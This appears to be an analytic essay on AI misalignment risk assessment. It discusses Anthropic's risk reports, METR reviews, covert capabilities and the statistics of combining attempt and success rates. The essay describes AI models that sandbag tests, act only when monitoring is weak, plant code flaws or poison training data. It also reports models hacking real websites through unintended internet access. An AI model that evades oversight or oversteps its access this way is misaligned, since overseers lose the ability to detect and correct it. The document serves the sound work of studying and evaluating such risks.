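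They judged, in effect, that the July models, with the access they had, would probably have failed to cause a catastrophe even if they had been inclined to. This assumes that people knew roughly what the models could do. But according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a model already passes nearly every task, even a much stronger successor can score only a point or two higher.

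The claim also applies to a specific date, 15 July, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their review just over three months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's finding that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that pace, time horizons would have grown by about 85% between 15 July and the review's publication.

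The July models may not have had much room to grow more capable before an argument from inability stopped holding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model that crosses a warning threshold can still be far from dangerous, but an argument that it is unable to cause harm then needs to be renewed more often.

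#### How the two kinds of claim support each other

Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the report. The conclusion about the models' disposition depends on this claim about their capability. If the models can't hide misconduct, the absence of serious misconduct in the records is good evidence that they aren't inclined to it, but it is weak evidence if they can.

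The premise about capability also rests partly on disposition. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without leaving a trace, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and hold back. Poor results therefore show that the models lack these abilities only if they were trying, though good results would show that they have them.

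Evaluators can reduce this circularity by training a model on the tests themselves, which makes it harder for the model to keep holding back, and by examining its internal activity. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in the internal evidence and thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody was checking for incidents. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The rate was about one incident in 47,000 cases, so even with perfect detection, a test of 1,000 such cases would have had about a 98% chance of containing no incidents.

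METR has relied on different evidence in different reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) based its agreement partly on weeks of use without major incidents. That is evidence about what the model tends to do in the situations that arose during those weeks, but a new kind of access could create different situations.

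Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review is an outside opinion on Anthropic's argument, and the reviewers did not test the models again for it.

### Multiplying attempts by successes

Anthropic's report treats each kind of misalignment risk as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is correct if each factor applies to the same cases as the one before. But one team may measure how often a model attempts harm while another measures how often it succeeds when told to cause harm, and multiplying their averages can then give the wrong answer.

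Suppose a model meets two kinds of situation equally often:

| Situation | Attempts harm | Would succeed | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Well guarded | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 11% | 45% | 8.1% |

The true risk is 8.1%, but multiplying 11% by 45% gives 5.0%. The shortcut is wrong because attempts cluster where success is likely. If a is the chance of an attempt in a given situation and s is the chance that it would succeed, then

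$$E[a\,s] = E[a]\,E[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,s)$$

where E is the average over situations and the covariance measures how far a and s rise and fall together. Here a is always 9 points from its average and s is always 35 points from its own, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.09 × 0.35, or about 3.2%. That is the missing amount.

If the model made most of its attempts in the well-guarded situations instead, the risk would be only 1.8%, although both averages would be the same. To calculate the risk correctly, evaluators need the success rate in the situations where the model makes its attempts. In the table, that rate is 8.1 / 11, or 74%.

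A model's attempts might well cluster in this way. Anthropic counts misalignment as context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Mowshowitz objects that one such condition could be the model having the leverage to gain a lot. Anthropic has also written that the danger would depend partly on whether models had dangerous goals, "including intermittent ones", if they did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

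Clustering requires the model to be able to tell a weakly guarded system from a well-guarded one. Suppose an earlier version couldn't do this and attempted harm in 11% of situations of both kinds, for a risk of 5.0%. If an upgrade taught it to tell them apart and produced the pattern in the table, the risk would rise to 8.1%, but the average attempt rate and the average success rate would stay the same. An evaluator who tracked only those averages would report no change in either capability or propensity.

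Safeguards can add to the error. Suppose they stop 30% of otherwise successful attempts in weakly guarded situations and 90% in well-guarded ones. The true risk is then 5.6%, while multiplying the three averages gives 2.0%.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's argument that it would probably catch a model before it did serious harm. The company expects that a model would make many attempts, many of them while monitored, and that at least one would be detected. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of 50 is 99.5%. If the model mostly waits until monitoring is weak, so that the chance per attempt falls to 1%, the chance of catching at least one drops to about 40%. The argument therefore depends on the model being bad at one of the covert capabilities, choosing when to act.

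Evaluators who know only the averages can still set an upper limit on the risk. A model can't cause harm more often than it attempts to, or more often than it would succeed if it always tried, so the risk in the example is at most 11%. This limit holds however the attempts are distributed, as long as both averages are accurate.

### Rules that list capabilities and propensities separately

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety lists capabilities and propensities separately among the possible sources of the most serious risks. The capabilities include offensive hacking and manipulating or deceiving people. The propensities include hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

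Some of these entries belong on both lists. As Kalai and colleagues showed, a model may invent answers because it never learned the facts or because its training favoured guessing. Unreliable performance is even odder to class as a propensity, since Harding and Sharadin define having a capability partly as succeeding reliably. Google DeepMind treated a model's manipulative replies as a measure of propensity, whereas the Code lists manipulation as a capability.

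A developer has to consider both lists, so it must still assess a risk that has been put on the wrong one. But the mistake can do harm if the developer uses the classification to choose its tests. A company that treated hallucination purely as a propensity might test whether the model guesses less when wrong answers are penalised, but never test whether it loses track of long documents. It is safer to put a mixed behaviour on both lists and run tests that vary both the demands of the task and the model's incentives.

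METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly separates what AI agents are capable of from whether they would attempt harmful actions. It rates incidents partly by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Because the agent must do so knowingly, this measure of inclination also depends on its ability to understand the situation. An agent that deletes another team's files because it doesn't understand whose they are has not knowingly overreached. If a later version understands and deletes them anyway, its rating goes up, even though the loss is the same. A rise in such ratings could therefore come from better understanding, greater willingness or both.

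### Whether borderline cases spoil the clear ones

Some cases are clear even though others mix capability and disposition. A model that has never received a company's password can't reveal it, except by a lucky guess. A model that gives working instructions for a poison whenever a user mentions chemistry homework clearly has the ability, whatever it does for other users. An assessor can act on either fact without deciding how to classify sycophancy.

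Borderline cases tend to occur where the risk is greatest. Developers train models to decline the most dangerous tasks, so those tasks produce the most refusals that could hide an ability. The most capable models are also the most likely to recognise a test. Being able to classify most of a model's behaviour therefore doesn't help much if a safety case depends on the rest.

How much this blurring matters depends on how many clear cases an argument requires. The orthogonality thesis holds if there is one possible system for each pairing of ability and goal, so mixed cases elsewhere do not affect it. An argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe holds only if the model would fail on every route to one. Anthropic's report considers eight routes, such as planting hidden flaws in code and poisoning the training data of future models. If a company judged that its model could manage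 none of the eight, and each judgement independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight were right would be only about 66%.

The errors may instead have a common cause. If evaluators have underestimated the model's ability to hide what it is doing, they could be wrong about all eight routes at once. The chance that all eight are closed might then be as high as 95%, but in the remaining cases none would be. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

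An argument that separates "cannot" from "will not" can also miss harms that fit neither category. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz relays an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares that a model could carelessly launch a large number of other agents, which then do harm. The first model need not be misaligned, and it would not have shown any skill at sabotage. An argument that covers only deliberate harm would miss this case, so the assessor has to consider accidental harm separately.

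One way to avoid classifying doubtful cases is to follow Shevlane and colleagues' cautious rule and assume the worst about how a model will be used or behave. In the attempt and success calculation, this means setting the attempt rate to 100%, which gives a risk of 45%. The rule is reassuring only while models are weak. As the success rate approaches 100%, an argument that the risk is low has to rest on how rarely the model attempts harm or on the safeguards that stop it. METR's reviewers gave less weight to those grounds in October.
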